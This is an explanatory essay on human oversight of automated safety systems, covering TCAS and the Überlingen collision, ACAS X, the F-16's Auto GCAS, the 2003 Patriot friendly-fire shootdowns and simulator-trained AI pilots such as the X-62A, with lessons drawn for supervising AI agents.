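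*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains how TCAS picks the advisory. It first projects a standard climb and a standard descent, and chooses the direction that leaves more vertical distance at the closest point. In both projections, the pilot does nothing for five seconds and then changes the aircraft's vertical speed at a steady rate. TCAS then tries advisories of increasing strength in the chosen direction and selects the weakest that gives enough room. In one example, the aircraft needs 400 feet of separation. Neither limiting the climb nor levelling off would provide it, so TCAS tells the pilot to descend at 1,500 feet per minute. Descending at 2,500 would disturb the flight more than necessary.

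If both aircraft have TCAS, they must not dodge in the same direction. The computer on the aircraft with the lower transponder identification number chooses first. If it chooses to climb, it sends "Do not climb" to the other computer, which can then choose only from the downward advisories.

This coordination greatly reduces the risk of collision in simulations that Katz and colleagues cite. TCAS cuts the risk by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and by about 62 if both have it and both pilots respond.

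### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo jet was flying north from Bergamo to Brussels. A Tupolev 154 with 60 passengers was flying west from Moscow to Barcelona. Both were at 36,000 feet on paths that crossed near the German town of Überlingen, and one controller in Zurich was responsible for them.

The Zurich controller was mostly occupied with a delayed Airbus, which he was handling on a second screen and a different radio frequency. His colleague had gone to rest, as managers had allowed on quiet nights for years. Technicians were working on the radar system, and the controller did not know that this had disabled the visual warning of conflicts. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision and tried to phone Zurich, but he couldn't get through.

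The official German account, the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), reconstructs the last minute from the flight recorders, the radio traffic and the data stored in both TCAS units. (The BFU is the country's air accident investigator.)

| Seconds to collision | Boeing 757 | Tupolev 154 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS: "Traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "Traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | | The controller starts to order a quick descent to 35,000 feet, in a message lasting almost eight seconds |
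| 36 | TCAS: "Descend, descend". The captain starts down about two seconds later | TCAS: "Climb, climb", just as the pilot pushes the nose down |
| 33 | | The copilot points out that TCAS says climb. The instructor answers that the controller is guiding them down |
| 30 | | The pilot pulls back, and the descent stops steepening |
| 29 | | The controller repeats his order, and the instructor acknowledges it |
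| 27 | | The pilot pushes the nose down again |
| 22 | TCAS: "Increase descent" | |
| 13 | The crew reports a "TCAS descent", but the controller doesn't notice the message | |
| 8 | | TCAS: "Increase climb". The copilot again says that it is telling them to climb |
| 2 | The captain pushes the control column fully forward | |
| 1 | | The pilot pulls back hard |

The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people on board died.

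The Tupolev crew had some reason to trust the controller. He spoke first, he gave a reason, and their operations manual described TCAS in a way that put air traffic control above it. The copilot who objected had no official duties on that flight. The four pilots and navigators on board had all received TCAS training within the previous two years, but none of the crew had rehearsed a whole flight, with its distractions, in a simulator. The pilot pulled briefly on the controls 30 seconds before the collision, which may mean that he was undecided. The controller's second order came one second later.

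The heights suggest that either TCAS or the controller could have prevented the accident if both crews had followed it. If both had followed TCAS, the Tupolev would have climbed away from the descending 757. If neither aircraft had carried TCAS, the 757 would probably have stayed at 36,000 feet, and the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. The collision happened because one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller, and nobody learned of the conflict in time to withdraw either order. The controller had no display of TCAS advisories, so he depended on a radio report, which came 23 seconds after the advisory and partly overlapped with a call from the Airbus.

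TCAS also had a flaw. Kochenderfer and colleagues point out that it could have prevented the collision by detecting that the Tupolev was descending and telling the 757 to climb instead. The software could reverse an advisory in some circumstances, but its rules did not allow it here. EUROCONTROL's *Collision risk due to TCAS safety issues* (2010) estimated from 2005 data that this flaw and one other would together have caused about one collision every three years in European airspace. The other flaw was that pilots misunderstood the advisory "Adjust vertical speed" and moved the wrong way. A new version, 7.1, improved the reversal logic and, according to the FAA, replaced the confusing words with "Level off, level off".

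### The rule, and how often pilots follow it

Three months after the accident, the BFU recommended to the International Civil Aviation Organization that pilots should follow a TCAS advisory whatever the controller says, unless doing so would be too dangerous. In 2004 it added that they should never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory. The Swiss regulator, FOCA, similarly states in *Resolution advisories* (2025) that pilots must obey an advisory at once, even if it contradicts air traffic control.

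TCAS technically works by approval before action, since nothing happens until the pilot moves the controls. But approval is usually required so that a person can catch the machine's mistakes, and the rule tells the pilot not to check for them except in extreme cases. In terms of the earlier inequality, waiting for the pilot adds the delay *t* but does little to reduce the error rate, and the pilot may even add errors.

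In *What's going on up there?*, Michalski and Drozdowski took advisories that lasted at least eight seconds and used radar data to check what each aircraft was doing eight seconds in. They found that pilots followed only 38% of these advisories and ignored or contradicted 58%.

That scoring is strict enough to fail a pilot who responds as TCAS assumes. A pilot in level flight who reacts after five seconds needs another 3.1 seconds to reach a descent of 1,500 feet per minute, and the total of 8.1 seconds misses the limit by a tenth of a second. A pilot who was climbing when told to descend misses it by more, and the strict method may count a pilot who is still slowing the climb as doing the opposite of what was instructed.

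The second method allows for reaction time and for how fast an aircraft can change its vertical speed. It was applied to 894 advisories to climb, descend or level off. After eight seconds, pilots were following 55% of them and responding too weakly to 31%. They did not respond to 9%, responded too strongly to 4%, and went the opposite way on 1%. After 12 seconds the share followed was still only 54%, because more pilots were now responding too strongly. Airline crews fully followed 59% of advisories, compared with 40% for business jet pilots.

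Pilots did worst when the advisory required them to leave level flight. Of the 22 in level flight who received a TCAS advisory to climb, 15 had not responded after eight seconds, and neither had nine of the 16 who received one to descend. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not investigate the reasons. But in these cases a pilot has to change altitude on a machine's instruction when the flight seems to be going well, and a controller may have just confirmed the present altitude.

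Weak responses also reduced vertical separation. In close encounters, pilots who followed an advisory to descend passed the other aircraft at an average vertical distance of 393 feet, compared with 250 feet for those who didn't respond, though these averages come from five and nine cases respectively. In the closest case, a pilot did not respond to an advisory to climb, and the two aircraft were 24 feet apart vertically, though they may have been most of a nautical mile apart horizontally.

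It is hard to say whether pilots have improved. *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* (2011) cites an earlier study in which 23% of pilots moved in the opposite direction, and 64% moved in the right direction but too slowly or too gently. Most of the fall from 23% to 1% may come from the scoring, because the strict European method also classified about three in ten responses as opposite.

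According to 50SkyShades' *Risks from in flight pilot error persist*, Airbus equipped the autopilot on its A380 and A350 jets to fly the advised climb or descent without any action by the pilot, partly because it feared that pilots would react too slowly or incorrectly. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* presents the autopilot function as a remedy for poor compliance with the advisories. The division of authority on these aircraft is already close to that in an F-16.

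### ACAS X: calculating the advice

Engineers wrote the logic of TCAS by hand as a large set of if–then rules. By the 2000s it was giving many needless warnings in crowded airspace, and changing one rule could affect the others in ways hard to predict. Its successor, ACAS X, replaces the rules with a table of numbers that a computer calculates in advance.

The developers begin with a probability model of an encounter. For vertical advice, a situation consists of the height difference between the aircraft, their vertical speeds, the previous advisory and the time until they are dangerously close horizontally. The model gives the chance of each situation that could follow a second later. In the model, the other aircraft may speed up or slow down at random, and the pilot has a given chance of starting to respond in each second, rather than a fixed delay of five seconds. If that chance were one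 in five, the average delay would be about five seconds, but roughly one pilot in nine would not have reacted after ten.

The developers then assign costs. A collision has a huge cost, while an advisory, a stronger advisory and a reversal have small ones. The computer starts at the moment of possible collision and works backwards a step at a time. For each situation *s* and each possible advisory *a*, it calculates

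*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *C*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × min *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

Here *C* is the immediate cost, *P* is the probability that situation *s*′ comes next, and the last term is the cost of the best advisory available in that situation. The sum runs over all possible next situations. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that an ordinary desktop computer could solve a model with up to ten million situations in about ten minutes. There are more possible paths through the encounter than particles in the universe, and the method accounts for all of them without listing them.

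In flight, ACAS X looks up the penalties for its options once a second. Since its sensors are imperfect, it averages the penalties over the situations the aircraft might be in. As an invented example, suppose the penalty is 10,000 for a collision and 10 for an advisory. In situation A, the chance of a collision is 0.05% if ACAS X stays silent and 0.01% if it advises a climb, so the expected penalty is 5 for silence and 11 for the climb. In situation B, the chances are 1% and 0.1%, so the expected penalties are 100 and 20. If the sensors make A 70% likely and B 30% likely, the average is 33.5 for silence and 13.7 for the climb. ACAS X should therefore advise the climb, even though the aircraft is probably in the situation where silence is better.

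Some of the resulting advice would be hard for a person writing rules to think of. If both aircraft are level at almost the same height and still some way apart, it is better to wait, because the other aircraft may drift up or down, making it clearer whether to climb or descend. In a simplified version of the model, the best choice with less than five seconds left is to give no advisory, because it is too late for a climb or descent to prevent the collision.

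The optimisation depends on the accuracy of its model, so the developers tested the table separately on simulated encounters built from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. One statistical model generates the starting positions and speeds, and another generates each aircraft's movements from second to second. Controllers influence both aircraft in many encounters, so the models include this link between the two aircraft. There may be too little radar data for new kinds of aircraft, such as air taxis, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that developers then have to rely on expert judgement.

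*ACAS X*, from the Massachusetts computing centre MGHPCC, reports billions of virtual flight hours of testing. Real flights could not replace these simulations, because large jets now collide only about once in 650 million flight hours. Even a million hours of test flights would almost certainly include no collision, with or without the new system. Flight tests are useful for checking other things, such as whether the sensors work as modelled and whether crews find the advice usable. The developers planned a first proof-of-concept flight for 2013, and ACAS X has since become an accepted international standard.

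### How Auto GCAS saves an F-16

The US Air Force estimated that flying a working aircraft into the ground accounted for 75% of F-16 deaths and 26% of aircraft losses, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Warnings alone cannot prevent these crashes, because a pilot who has passed out in a hard turn doesn't hear them and one concentrating on a target may not take them in. The Air Force, the Defense Department and NASA began developing Auto GCAS for the F-16 in 2007.

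The computer compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain. It continually calculates the path the jet would follow if an automatic recovery started now, rolling the jet upright and pulling up at about five times the force of gravity. The computer does nothing as long as that path clears the ground with a margin. When the margin is almost gone and the pilot could no longer be expected to recover in time, it flies the manoeuvre. It returns control once the aircraft is heading safely away from the ground.

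A rough formula shows why it can wait so long. If the pull-up follows part of a circle, the height lost is about

*v*² × (1 − cos *γ*) / (*g* × (*n* − 1))

where *v* is the speed, *γ* the angle of the dive, *g* the acceleration due to gravity, and *n* the force of the pull-up as a multiple of gravity. A jet diving at 45 degrees and 250 metres per second loses about 470 metres during a pull-up with *n* = 5. Every second before the pull-up costs another 177 metres. If the computer warned the pilot and allowed five seconds for a response, as TCAS does, it would have to give the warning about 880 metres higher.

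Fighter pilots often dive towards the ground on purpose, so a system that needed those extra 880 metres would interrupt a lot of normal flying. Pilots would probably learn to ignore it or switch it off. Auto GCAS interferes less than a warning system would because it doesn't need to wait for a person. Without an approval step, the machine can also gather evidence for longer before it acts, which reduces its error rate *p*. The earlier inequality leaves out this argument for autonomy.

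The designers gave the system three rules in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. They ranked avoiding collisions last even though it is the system's purpose. If the position data are doubtful, for example, an automatic pull-up might be dangerous, so the first rule is a reason to leave the pilot in control. The second rule keeps the system from acting early just to be safe. The designers accepted that the system would fail to prevent some crashes so that pilots would leave it switched on.

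Auto GCAS needs no action from the pilot, but the pilot can override it by taking over control, as Defence Blog reports. It therefore protects even an unconscious pilot, whereas a pilot who does not respond to a TCAS advisory stays on the original course.

By May 2020, Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, credited Auto GCAS with saving ten pilots and nine aircraft (one presumably had two people on board). Air & Space Forces Magazine had earlier put the figure at four pilots. The Air Force had more than 600 F-16s flying with the system. Lockheed has an interest in the result, but Auto GCAS rescues are easier to verify than most prevented accidents. The system acts so late that investigators can calculate from the recorded flight path whether the jet would have hit the ground. A rescue is harder to confirm if the pilot was conscious and may have been about to pull up anyway.

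Calculating an error rate for Auto GCAS would require counting needless pull-ups and crashes it should have prevented, as well as rescues. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Air Force squadron that flight-tested the system before installation began in 2013 was still testing fixes for problems that had come up in service. The squadron was also working on a system that combines Auto GCAS with automatic avoidance of other aircraft, which requires solving the same coordination problem as TCAS.

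### Why pilots could accept a machine at the controls

Auto GCAS deals with one narrow hazard, hitting the ground. The ground doesn't move, and the computer, which has a map of it, needs only a single calculation to find how much room is left. The recovery is always the same and lasts seconds. A needless pull-up might spoil an attack run or strain the pilot's neck, but the pilot can usually go back to what he was doing. In air defence, where Patriot missile crews in 2003 had a window in which to veto a launch, a needless launch could kill people. Engineers also spent about six years developing and testing Auto GCAS before the Air Force began to install it, and every aircraft of the same type flies the recovery in much the same way.

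Avoiding another aircraft is harder to hand over to an automated system, because the other aircraft can also move and its pilot may be following different instructions. Airline passengers may also not be wearing seat belts, so an abrupt manoeuvre could injure someone. These risks justify advisories that call for gentle manoeuvres, but they are weak reasons for leaving the flying to the pilot, who is supposed to carry out the same manoeuvre as the system would.

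An AI agent that repairs a bank's payment system has few of the features that helped Auto GCAS. It usually has no measurement like height above the ground to show when the last safe moment has come. It can also choose from thousands of commands and combine them in ways that nobody has tested. Even AI pilots trained in simulation use a fixed set of flight controls, and their aircraft follow known laws of physics.

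An AI agent that handles bank outages is also harder to test than ACAS X. The developers of ACAS X could use months of radar tracks to model how aircraft behave near one another, and regulators could approve a single table for all aircraft. Banks run different software and change it every week, so no comparable model of outages exists. If the developer replaces the agent's underlying AI model, some earlier test results may no longer apply.

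A conflict like the one at Überlingen can arise when more than one party can give orders during an incident. Suppose a bank's AI agent moves all customers from server A to server B because A is failing, while an engineer who suspects B is at fault shuts it down. Either repair might have worked alone, but together they take the whole service offline. The bank could require everyone to follow the agent once it has announced an action, or it could let the engineer's instruction stop the agent. It needs to choose the rule before an incident, and the agent and the engineer each need to see immediately what the other is doing. A message in a busy chat channel could go unnoticed as easily as the 757 crew's radio call.

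Some software faults do resemble a dive towards the ground. If a disk has 60 gigabytes free and is filling at one gigabyte a minute, it will be full in an hour. If deleting temporary files takes two minutes, an agent can alert an engineer at once and delete the files only if nobody has responded when five minutes remain. For this to be as safe as an automatic pull-up, the agent must be unable to delete anything except files that engineers have already marked as disposable, and it must check that the disk hasn't started filling faster.

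## Patriot missile batteries in 2003: a veto that did not protect

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. A Patriot battery has missile launchers, a radar and a control station on the ground, and it can defend against aircraft and missiles. Like Auto GCAS, it can act without waiting for approval. The Army relied on the people in the control station to stop a mistaken launch.

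### How Patriot decides what to shoot

The radar follows each object in the sky as a "track", which a computer classifies as, for example, an aircraft, a ballistic missile, or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's signals. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the computer identifies hostile missiles by their flight path and other characteristics, including whether they answer an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query. The battery sends this query by radio, and equipment on a friendly aircraft should reply with a code. Coalition aircraft in Iraq used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, and an encrypted one, Mode 4. A friendly aircraft with broken equipment doesn't reply, so it fails this check just as a missile does.

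John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, draws on more than 35 years of work on air defence systems to describe Patriot's two operating modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, Patriot cannot fire until an operator authorises it, which is approval before action. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which is a veto window. The crew can also abort a missile in flight.

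The automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where objects are easier to confuse with one another. Hawley's early studies suggested that the automatic mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft, and when the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised units not to use that mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles. Analysts still dispute how many Scuds they hit, but the Army was confident in the automatic mode after the war.

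### The Tornado, 23 March

Early on 23 March, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. As it began to descend, a Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an IFF query and got no reply. The crew fired, and their missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

The Ministry of Defence says that the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says it had less than ten seconds. He mentions the figure only in passing, and the two sources may be timing different parts of the engagement. I give the British inquiry's figure more weight because the inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements.

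The crew did not know that the Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault. The most likely cause was a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery's own equipment could check Mode 4, but it had no Mode 1 codes loaded. Its communications gear was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. This left them with little information about which friendly aircraft were nearby.

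The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado's descent happened to match them. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have. The missing IFF reply might have looked to the crew like confirmation, but it was already one of those criteria. The crew had almost no independent evidence to help them catch the computer's mistake.

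The crew might still have caught the error by waiting. The board concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, whereas Auto GCAS holds off until the last safe moment. Waiting would also have been frightening for this crew, who believed that a missile was aimed at them, and the rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence.

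The two sources also leave some doubt about which mode the battery was in. The ministry writes that the crew launched the missile, which suggests that they approved the launch, while Hawley blames both shootdowns on the Army's reliance on automatic mode. The crew could have prevented the launch in either mode.

### The F/A-18, 2 April

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders apparently wanted another check before each launch. According to Hawley, units left Patriot in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready". This improvised approval step relied on everyone remembering what the ready command would do.

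On 2 April, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic-missile track. The tactical director, the officer in charge at the battalion's control centre, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare for a launch. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The tactical director either did not know this would happen or forgot under pressure.

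The Register (2004) reports that two Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 returning to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Patriot's newer interceptor, the PAC-3, switches to its own seeker as it nears the target. There was no ballistic missile to hit, and the seeker found White's aircraft.

Hawley does not say how long the tactical director had. An Army board decided there had been enough evidence to abort the engagement after launch, and recommended a formal reprimand. Hawley considers that judgment hindsight, and doubts that the launch crew knew for certain that they had hit an aircraft.

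The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado believed a wrong classification. The tactical director also failed to realise that the machine was about to act. That is a different problem, and it could easily occur with an AI agent. Suppose an engineer stops an agent from restarting a database by cutting off its access, but leaves the restart in its queue. An hour later, a colleague restores access so that the agent can read some logs, and the queued restart runs and takes the database down.

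### Drills and judgement

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who led the Army's air defence branch, asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The researchers spent months reading investigation documents, interviewing staff and watching crews train. Hawley concluded that the crews had largely done what the Army had taught them.

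The Army taught crews to fight air battles much as it taught them to set up their equipment, through fixed routines. Its own board of inquiry criticised these "rote drills" and said Patriot was too lethal for "crews trained to such a limited standard". A routine works well for setting up a launcher because the steps always come in the same order, but in an air battle an operator can perform each step correctly and still not understand what is happening.

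Operational tests had already shown that the computer sometimes misclassified tracks, but the Army did not teach operators this in training. Crews therefore had little reason to doubt the display and little practice at finding its mistakes. Hawley attributes the shootdowns partly to **automation bias**, the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it against other evidence. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is fully automated in practice, even if the rules give humans control.

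The crew clearly lacked practice with good feedback, Kahneman and Klein's second condition for skilled intuition. Real attacks were rare, as they had been for the *Vincennes*, and the crew could learn from a drill whether they had followed the procedure, but not whether the track was really a missile.

Hawley has an interest in this explanation, since he had been warning the Army about automatic mode for years. But he wrote his main warning in 1992, so he did not invent the theory to fit the accidents. He also admits that researchers in his field are good at predicting what kinds of error people will make but very weak at predicting how many they will make or when.

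### How much training a supervisor needs

*Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) compares the time people spent preparing for Patriot with the time they spent preparing for a similar civilian job. The American Patriot figures are estimates from experts consulted for the paper.

| Job | Time to qualify |
|---|---|
| US Patriot control officer | about 8 months |
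| US Patriot control assistant | about 9 months |
| Israeli Patriot control officer | at least 31 months |
| US en-route air traffic controller | 28 to 40 months |

They also cite an estimate that a beginner needs at least 5,000 hours of practice, or about two years of full-time work, to become an entry-level expert at any complex activity. Other researchers say 10,000. More than half of the initial course for American control assistants covered maintenance, while the Israelis trained their operators only in fighting the air battle. Israeli operators also took regular practical exams after qualifying, and anyone who failed came off alert duty.

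Hawley and colleagues do not claim that 31 months is the right length. They did not compare how often American and Israeli crews made mistakes, so the table is only weak evidence that more training would have saved either aircraft. They also think the kind of practice matters as much as the amount. An operator needs a coach who explains why each decision was good or bad. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, wanted exercises to include surprises, but Hawley and colleagues warn that a surprise soon becomes another drill if crews learn it as an isolated fault.

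I think training would have helped more with the F/A-18 than with the Tornado. An officer who had often practised switching between modes would probably have known what "ready" meant. In the Tornado case, a veteran might have known to wait, but would still have had the same symbol, the same missing reply and the same bad radio link.

By 2017 Hawley was more pessimistic about training as well. He was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for this job, because people are so bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right. He said that expecting people to supervise a complex automated system reliably was in many respects "an unreasonable performance expectation". If he is right, better training would improve a veto but could not make it dependable.

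### The case for firing quickly

Patriot also stopped ballistic missiles, as the Army had sent it to do. The Defense Science Board (2005) reports that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The Board judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably successful, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, say that crews in both Gulf wars used automatic mode against ballistic missiles, with operators monitoring.

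These engagements are too fast and complicated for a person to control directly. In a saturation attack, where many missiles arrive together, people who insisted on checking each one could be overwhelmed, and some missiles would get through. Hawley accepts this and supports a high level of automation for such attacks. In terms of the earlier inequality, delay can do so much harm that even a fairly good human check isn't worth waiting for.

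After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to get authorisation, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. Patriot fired no more missiles in that campaign, but no more ballistic missiles came either, so nobody found out how much harm the delay would have done.

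The argument for speed is weaker for the Tornado, because the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and waiting would probably have corrected the classification. The argument also depends on there being many enemy missiles. In 2003 the coalition flew 41,000 sorties, and the Defense Science Board estimates that there were about 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile engaged. If the computer had mistaken one flight in 4,500 for a missile, crews would have seen about as many false missiles as real ones. The board thought Patriot's largely automatic operation would suit a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for this war.

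Several of the proposed remedies would reduce the machine's error rate, *p*, without adding to the delay, *t*. The British inquiry wanted narrower criteria for classifying missiles and an IFF check with every aircraft after take-off. It also thought that the Tornado might have taken a different route if planners had considered where the Patriot batteries were. The Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft and repairs to Mode 4, which had performed very poorly in Iraq and in many exercises. These remedies should come before any argument about who gets the veto.

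### What changed afterwards

The Army replaced the improvised standby arrangement with a feature called Weapon Safe, which Hawley describes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). When it is on, an operator must explicitly consent to each engagement. The Army also increased oversight of firing decisions and began teaching operators how to question the computer's classifications. As of 2017, the Air Force still had to authorise Patriot launches.

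Training changed less than equipment. Hawley reports that courses did not become much longer and that the Army still moved people to other jobs before they became proficient. In a 2006 test of new software, crews still had friendly-fire incidents like those of 2003. According to Armed Forces Journal, the Pentagon's head of operational testing later found that operating Patriot took more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

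For the Army-sponsored study *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019) interviewed 29 Patriot soldiers and asked them to rank eight problems by how badly each could harm a mission, with 8 as the worst. An incomplete understanding of how the system works averaged 6.9, while automation bias averaged 3.0. Most soldiers said their training had emphasized automation bias so heavily that they would not simply accept a firing recommendation.

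That could mean the reforms worked. But warrant officers, the Army's technical specialists, worried more about automation bias than others did, and highly experienced soldiers said operators might still rely too much on the system in other ways. The groups were too small for a firm comparison. Drzymala and colleagues also note that operators work shifts of 12 to 24 hours when deployed but rarely do such long watches in training, so they get little practice at staying alert.

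*Machine Failing* (2024) uses the Patriot shootdowns as one of four cases to argue that flaws in how the military acquires systems and develops software contribute to accidents. Hawley similarly complains that the Pentagon usually fixes a system's requirements at the start and leaves most of the serious testing until the design is nearly finished, when it is too late to change much.

### What a veto needs, and what two accidents can't tell us

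The lesson for AI agents is only that a veto gives little protection if the person holding it has not practised on the machine's mistakes, has no evidence apart from the machine's own, or doesn't know what the machine will do next. Before a bank counts an engineer's veto as a safeguard, it could plant wrong diagnoses in exercises and count how many the engineer stops in the time available. If the engineer stops almost none, the agent is acting alone, and the bank should decide whether to allow that.

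The war doesn't provide a reliable error rate. Hawley gives a rate of 18%, since two of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units hit friendly aircraft. Even if we treat these as 11 independent trials, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 52%. They weren't independent trials under fixed conditions, because units changed their procedures after the first accident.

The 18% also depends on how many missiles Iraq fired. If Patriot had engaged 90 ballistic missiles and hit the same two aircraft, the figure would have been about 2%, even though it treated friendly aircraft no differently. Dividing the shootdowns by sorties instead gives one per 20,500 sorties. The Defense Science Board points out that the batteries may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, and dividing by those observations would give a far smaller rate.

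None of these figures is the *p* or *q* in the inequality. To estimate the value of the veto, we would have to know how many mistaken launches crews prevented, and how often Patriot would have fired wrongly with nobody watching. We also lack a fair comparison with people acting on their own judgement. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004) lists an incident on 25 March, between the two shootdowns, in which an American F-16 fired a missile at a Patriot radar that had illuminated it. The pilot had mistaken a friendly battery for an enemy one, but nobody was hurt.

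## AI pilots trained in simulation and flown in real aircraft

Patriot crews got little useful feedback from either real attacks or drills. An AI agent can practise a decision millions of times in a simulator and get a score each time, but the score is only as accurate as the simulator. Since 2022, engineers have flown simulator-trained AI pilots in a modified F-16 fighter and in small racing drones.

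Flying meets Kahneman and Klein's first condition well. The same control movement at the same speed has nearly the same effect every time, and a mistake usually becomes apparent within seconds. If simulated experience doesn't carry over to real flight, it will probably carry over even less well to less predictable settings.

### Reinforcement learning and the AlphaDogfight Trials

These AI pilots learned by **reinforcement learning**, a form of trial and error. A program observes its situation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. It then adjusts itself so that actions leading to a high total reward become more likely. The result is a policy, a rule that turns each observation into an action. Developers don't have to specify how to fly, only choose the reward and build the world in which the program practises.

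In 2019 DARPA, a US military research agency, picked eight teams to train AI agents for dogfights, which are close-range battles between fighter aircraft. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulator and some practice opponents. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how the laboratory's best opponents learned by fighting older versions of themselves. Once a new version won often enough, the laboratory froze a copy, added it to the pool of opponents and continued training. Designers can speed up learning by adding small rewards for good flying along the way, but DeMay and colleagues warn that this can encourage behaviour nobody intended.

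In the final, on 20 August 2020, an agent from a small company called Heron Systems fought an experienced F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, who wore a virtual-reality headset. The agent won 5–0, and according to the Center for Public Integrity, Banger never fired a shot.

The simulation made the agent's task easier by giving it perfect information about both aircraft. C4ISRNET reports that expert commentators said this never happens in the field. The agent also didn't have to decide when to fire, because, as Aviation Week's *DARPA* explains, an aircraft did damage just by keeping its opponent inside a narrow cone 3,000 feet long.

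The simulator also left out two safety rules from real training. Pilots must stay at least 500 feet apart, and they may not shoot from nearly head-on. Both aircraft routinely broke these limits, and Heron's agent won mostly through accurate head-on attacks as the two aircraft met. Ignoring the rules was not cheating, since they would not apply in a real war. But Banger had spent years forming habits around them, while the agent had learned in a simulator where near misses had no consequences.

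The agent also had a weakness that the score didn't reflect. Justin Mock, a fighter pilot who commentated for DARPA, noticed that it often turned away from its opponent towards where it expected the other aircraft to go. It recovered because its aim was better. With less exact information about the target's position, it might have aimed worse and failed to recover from the same mistake. DARPA's programme manager, Dan Javorsek, told Fortune (2020) that pilots "never trust anything that's in simulation and modeling alone".

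### From the simulator to the X-62A

AI pilots next flew the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that engineers had modified to imitate the handling of other aircraft. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) dates the aircraft's first flights under AI control to early December 2022.

According to DefenseScoop (2024), the team made 21 test flights by September 2023 and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software in the process. That is an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight, so the flights tested a system that was still changing. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said that flying the agents was critical to checking how real flight differed from the simulator. The official's team could update an agent with flight data and fly it again within hours.

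The team could work this fast partly because the X-62A has a "safety trip" system, which disconnects the experimental software if the aircraft leaves set limits. InternetUA's *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* (2026) notes that safety pilots also stay on board. Their ability to take over looks like a stronger safeguard than the Patriot crews' veto, because they can look out of the window and feel the aircraft move, and so don't depend on the agent for all their evidence.

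Safety pilots make error rates harder to measure, though. If a pilot takes over before a dangerous manoeuvre, nobody learns for certain how it would have ended. In the earlier inequality, *q* is the error rate with a human check and *p* is the rate for the agent alone. A clean record with safety pilots aboard is evidence about *q*, but much weaker evidence about *p*.

In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a human-piloted F-16. Edwards Air Force Base, where the tests took place, describes them as the first dogfights between an AI and a human in real aircraft. The Air Force and DARPA published the number of flights and the scale of the software changes, but not who won, so there is no public result from real flight to compare with the 5–0 score in simulation.

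*AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) reports that in May 2024 Frank Kendall, the Secretary of the Air Force, rode in the X-62A as it pursued a crewed jet at more than 550 miles per hour. His ride showed how much confidence the Air Force had in the safety arrangements, but one flight adds little evidence about performance.

Tests in 2026 addressed one unrealistic feature of the 2020 contest, perfect information. In the HAVE HEAT project, the agent had to find its target using an infrared sensor, which shows the direction of a warm object well but doesn't directly measure its distance. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a crewed T-38 training jet in eight flights. That count comes from Lockheed Martin, which makes the sensor, and calculating a success rate would also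 require the number of intercepts attempted.

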